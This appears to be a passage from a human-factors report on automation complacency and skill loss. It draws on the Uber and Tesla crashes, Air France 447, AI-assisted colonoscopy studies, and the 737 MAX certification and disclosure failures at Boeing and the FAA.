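The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' "overreliance" on automation, inadequate training, the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. In *On Your Watch* (2002), Margareta Lützhöft and Sidney Dekker instead ask how automated systems could become better team players. Their approach is more useful to designers because it points to changes in the equipment. The receiver's display indicated dead reckoning only with a few small letters, and a more conspicuous warning could have prompted the officers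 to check without any change in their habits.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 370 feet away and traveling at about 45 mph. The system never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

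Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once a collision was imminent, and relied on the operator to intervene. It had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The operator was looking down toward her phone until about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

This is a clear case of checking too little. A hazard on a city street can become a collision within seconds, so a long look away is never safe. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

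It is less certain that automation caused the distraction, since people also look at phones while driving ordinary cars. The explanation is plausible because the automated system had been in control for about 19 minutes, on a route the car was driving for the second time that night. But the NTSB could not observe how the same operator would have behaved without automation.

The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human factors consultancy's website, described this as surprising, because the NTSB had accepted evidence that even short periods of monitoring an automated car reduce vigilance and slow people's responses. If the lapse was typical, Uber could have expected it. The NTSB's chairman, Robert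 Sumwalt, came close to this view when he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019).

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Tesla's driver assistance

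Uber's operator was a paid employee in an experimental car. Tesla sold Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, to the public. The NTSB investigated several fatal crashes in which drivers had not reacted:

- **Williston, Florida, 2016.** A car drove under a truck that was crossing the highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.
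- **Mountain View, California, 2018.** Autopilot steered a car into a damaged highway barrier while a game was running on the driver's phone. He had told relatives that Autopilot had veered toward the same spot before.
- **Delray Beach, Florida, 2019.** A car struck a crossing truck about ten seconds after the driver had turned Autopilot on.

The NTSB cited overreliance on automation in all three cases, but the explanations differ. The Williston case fits the theory best, because the driver showed hardly any sign of involvement over a long, uneventful stretch. The Mountain View driver knew that the system could fail at that place, so he had not simply overestimated it. In Delray Beach, ten seconds was far too short a time for vigilance to fade. If complacency explains that crash, the driver must have brought the habit from earlier trips.

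The NTSB also criticized Autopilot's design because it let drivers disengage from driving for long periods and use the system on roads for which Tesla had not intended it.

In an investigation closed in April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) analyzed 467 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of these. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do.

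These figures show that many drivers who crashed were not watching the road. Because they exclude drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash, they cannot be used to estimate how often Autopilot users stop watching. They also don't establish whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, which would require a comparison with similar trips without it.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software to give drivers more warnings. After crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the recall had worked. In October 2025 the agency opened another, covering nearly 2.9 million cars, into reports that Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws while drivers were supposed to be supervising it. California's motor vehicle department ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's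 use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and by February 2026 the company had stopped using the name in its marketing there.

### The 737 MAX crews

Complacency explains little about the MAX crews' response to MCAS. It develops while automation works well and a person's attention drifts to other things. On all three flights the stick shaker started around liftoff, so the pilots had no quiet period in which their attention could drift. The Lion Air crews also could not have neglected to monitor MCAS, because they did not know it existed. Hollnagel and Dekker similarly write that pilots "didn't stand much of a chance" against hidden software. This describes the Lion Air crews better than the Ethiopian crew, who had received a warning about the failure.

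The 737 MAX's automatic throttle normally reduces thrust soon after takeoff, and pilots see it do so on flight after flight. On Ethiopian 302 it did not, and the crew did not adjust the thrust themselves. A pilot who has learned to expect the reduction may stop checking the thrust, which would be complacency in the ordinary sense.

The evidence fits only part of this account. The pilots' remarks about their speed show that they knew the aircraft was too fast, so by then the problem was no longer a failure to check. They may not have connected the speed with the thrust, or they may have wanted to keep the power while they struggled to hold the nose up. Complacency is more plausible for the first minute, before MCAS activated, when a glance at the engine instruments would have shown that the thrust had not come down. Even then they had other urgent things to attend to, and the flight recorder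 does not show where either pilot was looking.

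## Taking over from automation and keeping the skill to do so

A person who notices that automation has failed still has to take over from it. Someone who has only been watching may not know the situation, such as how fast the aircraft is flying or what the autopilot has been correcting for, and may also have lost the skill they need. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

The two difficulties need different remedies. A relief driver who takes over a bus on an icy hill may drive well on ice but not know that the rear wheels have been slipping, and a short briefing would help. If he has not driven on ice for ten years, a briefing will not restore his skill. Bainbridge described both difficulties in 1983, and later researchers tried to measure them.

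### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, helped people make decisions while keeping varying amounts of control. When the expert system failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide for themselves. People who kept part of the control lost less awareness.

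The participants had no other task, so competing work, the usual explanation for complacency, cannot account for the result. The experiment was also too short for forgotten skill to be a likely explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person watching a computer choose a route can follow each step without working out how the facts fit together, which they would have to do if they were choosing the route themselves.

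### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If people are less aware of what is happening when they do less of a task, then more automation should improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task, such as making decisions as well as analyzing information, or does more of the work within a stage.

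The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They ranked the versions of automation in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely the results correlated with that order. A correlation of 1 means the result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

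| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The correlations describe only how the results rank, so they do not show how much worse people performed after a breakdown. The effect looked strongest when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing actions. The correlation there for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure appears to come from only two experiments, by overlapping teams.

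Even a real trade-off does not mean that less automation is better. Suppose more automation cuts routine errors from 10 to 4 per 1,000 flights. It fails once in 1,000 flights, and the chance that the crew does not recover rises from 10 to 30 percent. The airline avoids six routine errors for every 0.2 additional failed recoveries, so the change is worthwhile unless a failed recovery costs more than

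6 ÷ 0.2 = 30

times as much as a routine error. For a botched descent that wastes fuel, the airline should automate. For a crash, it should not.

Most of the 18 experiments used students on simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) instead tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and workload and performance after a failure did not change as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, so results from one cannot safely be used to predict behavior in the other.

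Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test because the equipment had failed while the automation was still working. The automation helped operators run a test procedure on the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve that would not close. They also objected that situation awareness was measured by asking operators which readings were important, which operators might know without knowing what the readings were. There were only eight crews in each condition, and the operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion.

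The objection about the valve is the most serious. The operators' procedure software kept working, so they never had to take over from it, and the experiment provides little evidence about takeover. It does show that professionals can use more automation without becoming noticeably worse at handling faults in the plant, which matters to control room designers. The lumberjack effect is therefore reasonably well supported for students in laboratories but unsettled for professionals at work.

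### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether pilots who rely on automation can still fly without it. Sixteen working airline pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flight hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Each flew with a second pilot who was working with the experimenters and carried out routine tasks on request, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

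The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot where to steer) off, yet the group made few serious errors when flying that way. On an abandoned landing, they missed two of 32 speed targets when they controlled the thrust themselves, and 12 of 32 when they steered by hand but left the thrust to the automatic throttle. Sharing a task with automation may therefore be part of the difficulty.

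Skills that required pilots to keep track of the flight and reason about it had held up less well. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do but no longer practiced. They could tune the beacons, but their more serious errors came when they did not check the chart for what came next. Six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing, and only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

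The experimenters also introduced three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the alerts that would normally announce them.

| Failure | Mentioned a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading display was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed displays were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

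Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they often did not respond correctly. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stick shaker at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Those who said they at least sometimes practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

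Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts more often wandered from the flight made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. This is consistent with the idea that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation does, but pilots who daydream may also be worse at these tasks for other reasons. The study tested each pilot once and had no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it shows which skills were weak, but we can only infer that pilots had lost them.

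Practice may matter more for basic flying than these results suggest. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had 57 Airbus pilots fly an approach and landing without the flight director. Performance differed significantly between pilots with very different levels of practice and training.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left two copilots in charge (AIN, *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012). Ice crystals then blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. Within four and a half minutes, the aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board (AeroSafety World, 2012).

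BEA's *Final Report* (2012) explains that the measured speeds became inconsistent, which disconnected the autopilot and switched the flight controls to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules an Airbus's computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, the computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft even if he pulls the stick all the way back, but under alternate law they do not. The copilot therefore suddenly had to fly by hand, without the stall protection he was used to.

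The aircraft was still flying normally, and valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute. Until then, holding a steady pitch and thrust would have been enough. Instead, the copilot pulled back, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. He kept pulling back for most of the descent. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew did not recover from the stall.

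A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed.

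The BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, recognized late that they had left their flight path, and never identified the stall. This resembles the out-of-the-loop problem, because the autopilot had been flying and the copilots suddenly had to work out both the aircraft's condition and the cause of the failure.

The accident is weaker evidence of lost skill. BEA also found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure there, so they had no such skills to lose. More hand-flying near airports, under normal law, would have given them only part of the practice they needed. In Casner's airspeed-failure test, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stick shaker, so confusion about airspeed does not by itself explain why a pilot would keep pulling back on the stick.

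With a better probe, the crew might not have had to take over from the automation. Airbus and Air France knew of the probe's deficiencies, and modifications had begun two days before the crash. The European Aviation Safety Agency had studied earlier icing events and decided not to make the change mandatory.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

To measure skill loss directly, researchers have to test the same people before and after they start using automation. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues came close to this at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a physician examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days.

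The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). The rate fell by six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

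The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancerous, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. Endoscopists may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, although advanced ones were too rare for the comparison to rule out a meaningful change.

The study was observational, and something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been overworked. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and differences between patients as possible explanations. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline was greater at clinics with higher initial detection rates. They took this to mean that even skilled practitioners are susceptible,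 but rates that start high partly by chance tend to fall anyway.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The figures show how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

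| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement while using AI was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, so the trial does not rule out a sizable loss. Some inexperienced endoscopists performed very few examinations in the last phase, and others may have improved only because they had practiced longer.

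The two results can both be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade after AI is removed. If so, the Polish endoscopists had probably changed how they searched the screen rather than lost the ability to recognize an adenoma. The Norwegian measure also excluded small polyps, where much of the Polish decline may have occurred. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years, although ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss.

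A clinic that uses AI for some examinations has to weigh the gain against the possible loss. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure and the Polish decline both held, a clinic would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used AI in more than

6.0 ÷ (6.0 + 8.1) ≈ 43 percent

of examinations. Patients examined without AI would still be worse off than before.

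### What skill loss explains about the 737 MAX crews

MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand, so neither crew that crashed had to take over from an autopilot when MCAS activated. The Ethiopian captain had taken over from the autopilot seconds earlier, but it had flown for only 32 seconds.

The closest match to the out-of-the-loop problem is the case of the first officer of Lion Air 610, although he took over from the captain rather than from automation. He had not been flying while the captain countered MCAS, so he had not felt how much trim was needed to counter each MCAS command. This may be why his own corrections were too short. His training records noted difficulty with manual flying, so weak flying skill could also explain the short corrections.

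Those records do not show that he had lost a skill. Investigators would need evidence that he had once flown better, and his difficulty in training may mean that he never fully mastered the task. The Ethiopian first officer had fewer than 400 hours of flying and little time for his skills to fade, so inexperience more naturally explains any weakness in his flying.

The Lion Air captain fits the pattern that Casner found. He made the control inputs needed to counter MCAS but did not identify the problem. Nobody had told him about MCAS. He may also have forgotten how to recognize a runaway stabilizer, or the stabilizer's interrupted movements may not have looked like a runaway to him.

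Casner's finding about speed may be more relevant to the Ethiopian crew. They steered by hand while the automatic throttle controlled the thrust, the same arrangement in which Casner's pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets. Those pilots had far more experience than the Ethiopian crew and were not struggling with the control column. A crew flying under these conditions could therefore let the speed build up even if they had not lost any skill.

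## What pilots and the regulator were not told

Before the Lion Air crash, airline pilots could not prepare for an MCAS failure because their manuals did not mention MCAS. The FAA also lacked important information when it certified the aircraft and decided how much training pilots needed. A regulator has months to check an automated system's design and demand corrections, while a pilot may have seconds to respond, but both depend equally on an accurate account of what the system does.

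### How the FAA delegates certification

US law lets the FAA authorize private companies to do part of its certification work. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), selected Boeing employees serve as authorized representatives who check whether designs meet FAA rules. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they do this work.

Boeing first writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that the design meets the rules. The FAA decides which approvals to keep for itself. For the rest, Boeing's engineers produce test results or analyses, and an authorized representative decides whether they are good enough. The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office handles the approvals the agency keeps and supervises the representatives.

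Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, because it gives them access to expertise they do not have. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that in the MAX program, the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the certification plans and later delegated more. The FAA at first kept responsibility for accepting the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated that too.

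The panel counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's ODA organization and 45 in the FAA office, of whom 24 were engineers. The office covered five airliner families and assigned two technical staff to each. Under delegation, the company's employees are meant to do most of the work, so these numbers do not prove that the office was understaffed. But the panel also found that some of the FAA's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX.

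Representatives could not easily take a concern to the FAA. Boeing's procedures required them to try to resolve it within the company's ODA organization first, and to submit a summary of any conversation with the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39 percent of responding representatives perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Representatives with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but the FAA office also interviewed representatives and required Boeing to correct a problem with undue pressure.

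### An addition to the speed trim system

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasizing that it was a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to present MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and an authorized representative agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the representative told the FAA about the reasoning.

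The description was technically defensible, since Boeing had built MCAS as an extension of speed trim, but it drew attention away from what was new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that MCAS moved the stabilizer to change how heavy the control column felt, whereas the stabilizer is normally used to trim the aircraft. The panel believed that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have required an issue paper, a document in which the agency and a manufacturer settle an unusual certification question, and that this work would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. The panel was writing after two crashes had shown this, so it may have overestimated how easily the specialists would have found the danger.

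The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had spread the description over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and the information went to FAA groups that had little contact with one another. The agency received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

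Boeing did not update its certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speed in 2016. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the extension, but the agency's certification engineers and the evaluators who decided on pilot training did not.

Boeing also shared information poorly among its own staff. Michael Teal, then the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee's staff that when he approved the 2016 extension, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated failure. He had relied on the advice of the program's engineers, none of whom he supervised. His account suggests that deliberate concealment explains only part of what the FAA missed, but it does not excuse the company, because other Boeing employees knew these facts.

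### The manual and the training decision

Pilots learn about the 737's systems and procedures mainly from Boeing's flight crew operations manual, which the FAA does not approve. An early draft of the manual described MCAS. On March 30, 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved extending MCAS to low-speed flight, the 737's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to accept the removal of MCAS from the manual, and the FAA agreed.

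The FAA officials who agreed to remove the description of MCAS from the pilots' manual did not learn until after the Lion Air crash that Boeing had extended the system to low-speed flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the extension with its request to remove the description. No formal process required specialists in certification, operations, maintenance and human factors to agree before the description was removed.

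The FAA decides how much training pilots need to switch from one version of an aircraft to another, using five levels from A to E. Level A can consist of reading printed material, and Level B allows computer-based lessons without a simulator. In August 2016 the agency provisionally approved Level B for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. Boeing had planned for up to 16 hours of lessons, but the FAA estimated that pilots could finish them in about two.

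The FAA was concerned that the many small differences between the two aircraft might together call for more than Level B training. Boeing replied that its earlier projects offered no precedent for this and that FAA guidance did not require considering cumulative effects. The agency accepted the reply in January 2016. Without an adequate description of MCAS, the evaluators could not judge what training it required, and they had no way of knowing that information was missing.

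A simulator requirement alone would not have prepared crews for an MCAS failure, because instructors who had never heard of MCAS would have had no reason to simulate one. Pilots might have spent the session on the new engines and displays instead.

### What simulator training would have cost Boeing

Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing had to reduce the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing

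200 × $1 million = $200 million,

or $391 million if Southwest had taken up every option.

Teal told the committee's staff that Level B training was a design objective. In 2013 Boeing managers rejected a proposal for a second, computed airspeed reading, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course. In March 2017 the chief technical pilot wrote to colleagues, about a possible simulator requirement, that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". He later talked at least one airline out of using simulator training.

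Avoiding unnecessary training is a legitimate aim. It saves airlines money, and pilots who fly both versions make fewer mistakes if the two behave alike. But the target also gave Boeing a reason to play down any feature that might require more training. The 2013 minutes are direct evidence that this incentive influenced how Boeing described MCAS. The evidence that it also influenced the manual is weaker, because a pilot who sincerely believed that crews would never encounter MCAS could also have asked for the deletion.

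### Boeing's case for leaving MCAS out

Boeing argued that pilots did not operate MCAS and should almost never encounter it. If it failed, the stabilizer would move without the pilots commanding it, and crews already had a procedure for that. By this reasoning, they could respond correctly without knowing which system had failed. Manuals also become harder to use if they describe every function that runs in the background.

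In January 2019, after the first crash, Boeing still maintained to the FAA that adding MCAS did "not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety", and it proposed Level A training on MCAS. On March 1, nine days before the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, the FAA warned that the planned software changes might not qualify for Level A.

The Lion Air 043 flight gives some support to Boeing's argument, since its crew used the cutout switches to stop the stabilizer and survived without knowing about MCAS. But the Ethiopian crew had received a warning and still crashed, so knowing about MCAS did not guarantee survival.

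Pilots would have learned from a good description of MCAS that pulling the column would not stop it, that it could start again after they trimmed, and that extending the flaps would disable it. The runaway stabilizer procedure included none of this. Knowing that extending the flaps disabled MCAS would have given the Lion Air 610 crew a strong reason not to retract them again. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that information about how MCAS worked and failed was critical for pilots.

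### The AOA DISAGREE alert

The AOA DISAGREE message appears in the cockpit when the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differ. The design that the FAA approved included it on every MAX, but in the delivered software it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which more than 80 percent of the fleet lacked.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing tested the software in July 2015 without noticing the fault, then reported it to the supplier in August 2017. An authorized representative agreed to postpone the correction until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce a larger version of the MAX. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work.

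Lion Air's manual, dated August 2018, still described the alert as if it worked. A pilot who relied on it could reasonably have taken the absence of a message to mean that the vanes agreed. The FAA's acting administrator later told the committee that safety regulations had not required the alert, but that Boeing had to supply a working one once it was part of the approved design.

The message would not have identified the faulty vane or mentioned MCAS, so it might not have saved either flight. It could have been more useful to mechanics. If the captain of Lion Air 043 had been able to report that the vanes disagreed, the mechanics would probably have looked at the part that Lion Air had just replaced.

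### Whether delegation was at fault

The official reviews agree that the FAA understood MCAS poorly but disagree about how far delegation was to blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is adequately involved. It thought the FAA had been too little involved with MCAS to assess the system independently, and that more involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

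The House committee's Democratic staff wrote that "excessive" delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing and that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. They documented four instances in which Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had failed to represent its interests, though not all of them broke the agency's rules.

The Transportation Department's inspector general began its review of the certification with a timeline that made no recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). In February 2021 it reported that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing's ODA structure did not make representatives independent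 enough, which is closer to the committee's position than to the panel's. According to HSToday, a later report from the same office found that the FAA's response to the accidents was also in line with its usual process for assessing risk.

One way to test these views is to ask who made each decision.

| Decision | Who made it | What the FAA missed |
|---|---|---|
| Describe MCAS as part of speed trim, 2013 | Boeing, with a representative's agreement | The wish to limit certification and training demands |
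| Approve safety documents related to MCAS | Representatives, after the FAA delegated the task | A chance to examine the details itself |
| Accept the removal of MCAS from the manual, 2016 | The FAA | The extension to low speed |
| Approve training without a simulator, 2016 | The FAA | How MCAS worked and could fail |
| Postpone the alert's correction, 2017 | Boeing, with a representative's agreement | The fault itself |

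Delegation played a direct part in three of these decisions. In two, a representative learned something the FAA would have wanted to know, and the committee found no sign that the representative passed it on. But the FAA made the decisions about the manual and the training itself, and got them wrong because its information was incomplete. Ending delegation would therefore not have solved the problem unless the FAA had also received better information. It would also have given 24 engineers the work of a much larger organization.

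### The criminal cases

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the evaluators and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the families of those killed, and about a tenth was a criminal penalty.

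Prosecutors charged Forkner separately in October 2021. They alleged that he had learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at low speed and had kept this from the evaluators. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him properly informed and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of all four counts of wire fraud that went to trial. The jury decided only whether prosecutors had proved their case against him beyond reasonable doubt, not whether the evaluators had the information they needed.

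The families objected that the Justice Department had not consulted them about the 2021 agreement. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that those who died were legally crime victims, which gave their representatives rights in the case. Boeing pleaded not guilty at an arraignment in January 2023, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, the department determined that Boeing had not met its compliance obligations under the agreement, as ch-aviation reports. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024.

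In 2025 the two sides instead negotiated a non-prosecution agreement worth $1.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025). O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (quoted in The Daily Record, *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case*, 2026). He held that a court could not block a dismissal just because it disagreed with the government about the public interest (Michigan Public, 2025). The Justice Department had argued that a trial might leave Boeing with no further punishment.

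Thirty-one families asked a federal appeals court to revive the criminal case against Boeing, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Fifth Circuit (2026) denied their petitions on March 31, finding that the Justice Department had not violated their rights. In May it declined to rehear the case, Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. Boeing has admitted in a settlement that its employees deceived the FAA, but no court has convicted the company or anyone who worked for it.

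### The 2020 law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, like MCAS, can move the flight controls or change the flight path without a pilot's command. Manufacturers must keep this information current as the design changes. The manuals must describe each such system and what crews should do if it fails.

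The law also requires the FAA to approve authorized representatives individually and bars Boeing's managers from interfering with their work for the agency. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

A company that knowingly withholds the required information faces a civil penalty, which the law originally capped at $1 million per violation. That amount is no more than the discount Boeing would have owed on a single Southwest aircraft, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. The possible cost of a grounding is a much stronger one. Neither deterrent helps when the people preparing the documents do not know what colleagues elsewhere have found, as in Teal's case.

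Evidence on how well the law works is mixed. In October 2022 the FAA told Boeing that some of its safety documents for the smallest version of the MAX were incomplete, including in their assumptions about how pilots would respond to failures. The agency had accepted this kind of assumption for MCAS. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganized its representatives to make them more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for example through decisions about pay. It is harder to tell whether manufacturers now disclose more, because omissions usually come to light only after something goes wrong.

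The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's 2021 recommendations, and two were still open in June 2026. One is to update the Changed Product Rule. The other is to set clearer procedures for the group that evaluates pilot training, including formal records of what the group approves.

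## Designing so that safety does not rest on a quick human rescue

Better information improves a crew's chance of rescuing an aircraft, but engineers can also design the aircraft so that nobody has to rescue it within seconds. A fail-safe system goes into a harmless state when part of it breaks. For example, a valve in a gas boiler shuts off the gas if the flame goes out. An error-tolerant system gives people time to recover from a mistake, as a computer does when it keeps deleted files for 30 days.

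Safety engineers generally prefer remedies that depend less on somebody noticing a problem. The best remedy is to remove the hazard, for example by shaping an aircraft so that it handles well without software like MCAS. If that is impractical, designers can limit how much the automation can do, make it detect bad inputs, or at least make its state visible. Training comes last because it helps only if the person is alert and quick enough.

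At the 737's past rate of about 100 false angle-of-attack warnings per billion flight hours, the original MCAS would cause 10 accidents if 1 crew in 10 failed to recover. Training that halved the share of failing crews would leave five. A monitor that stopped 99 in 100 false readings from moving the stabilizer would leave

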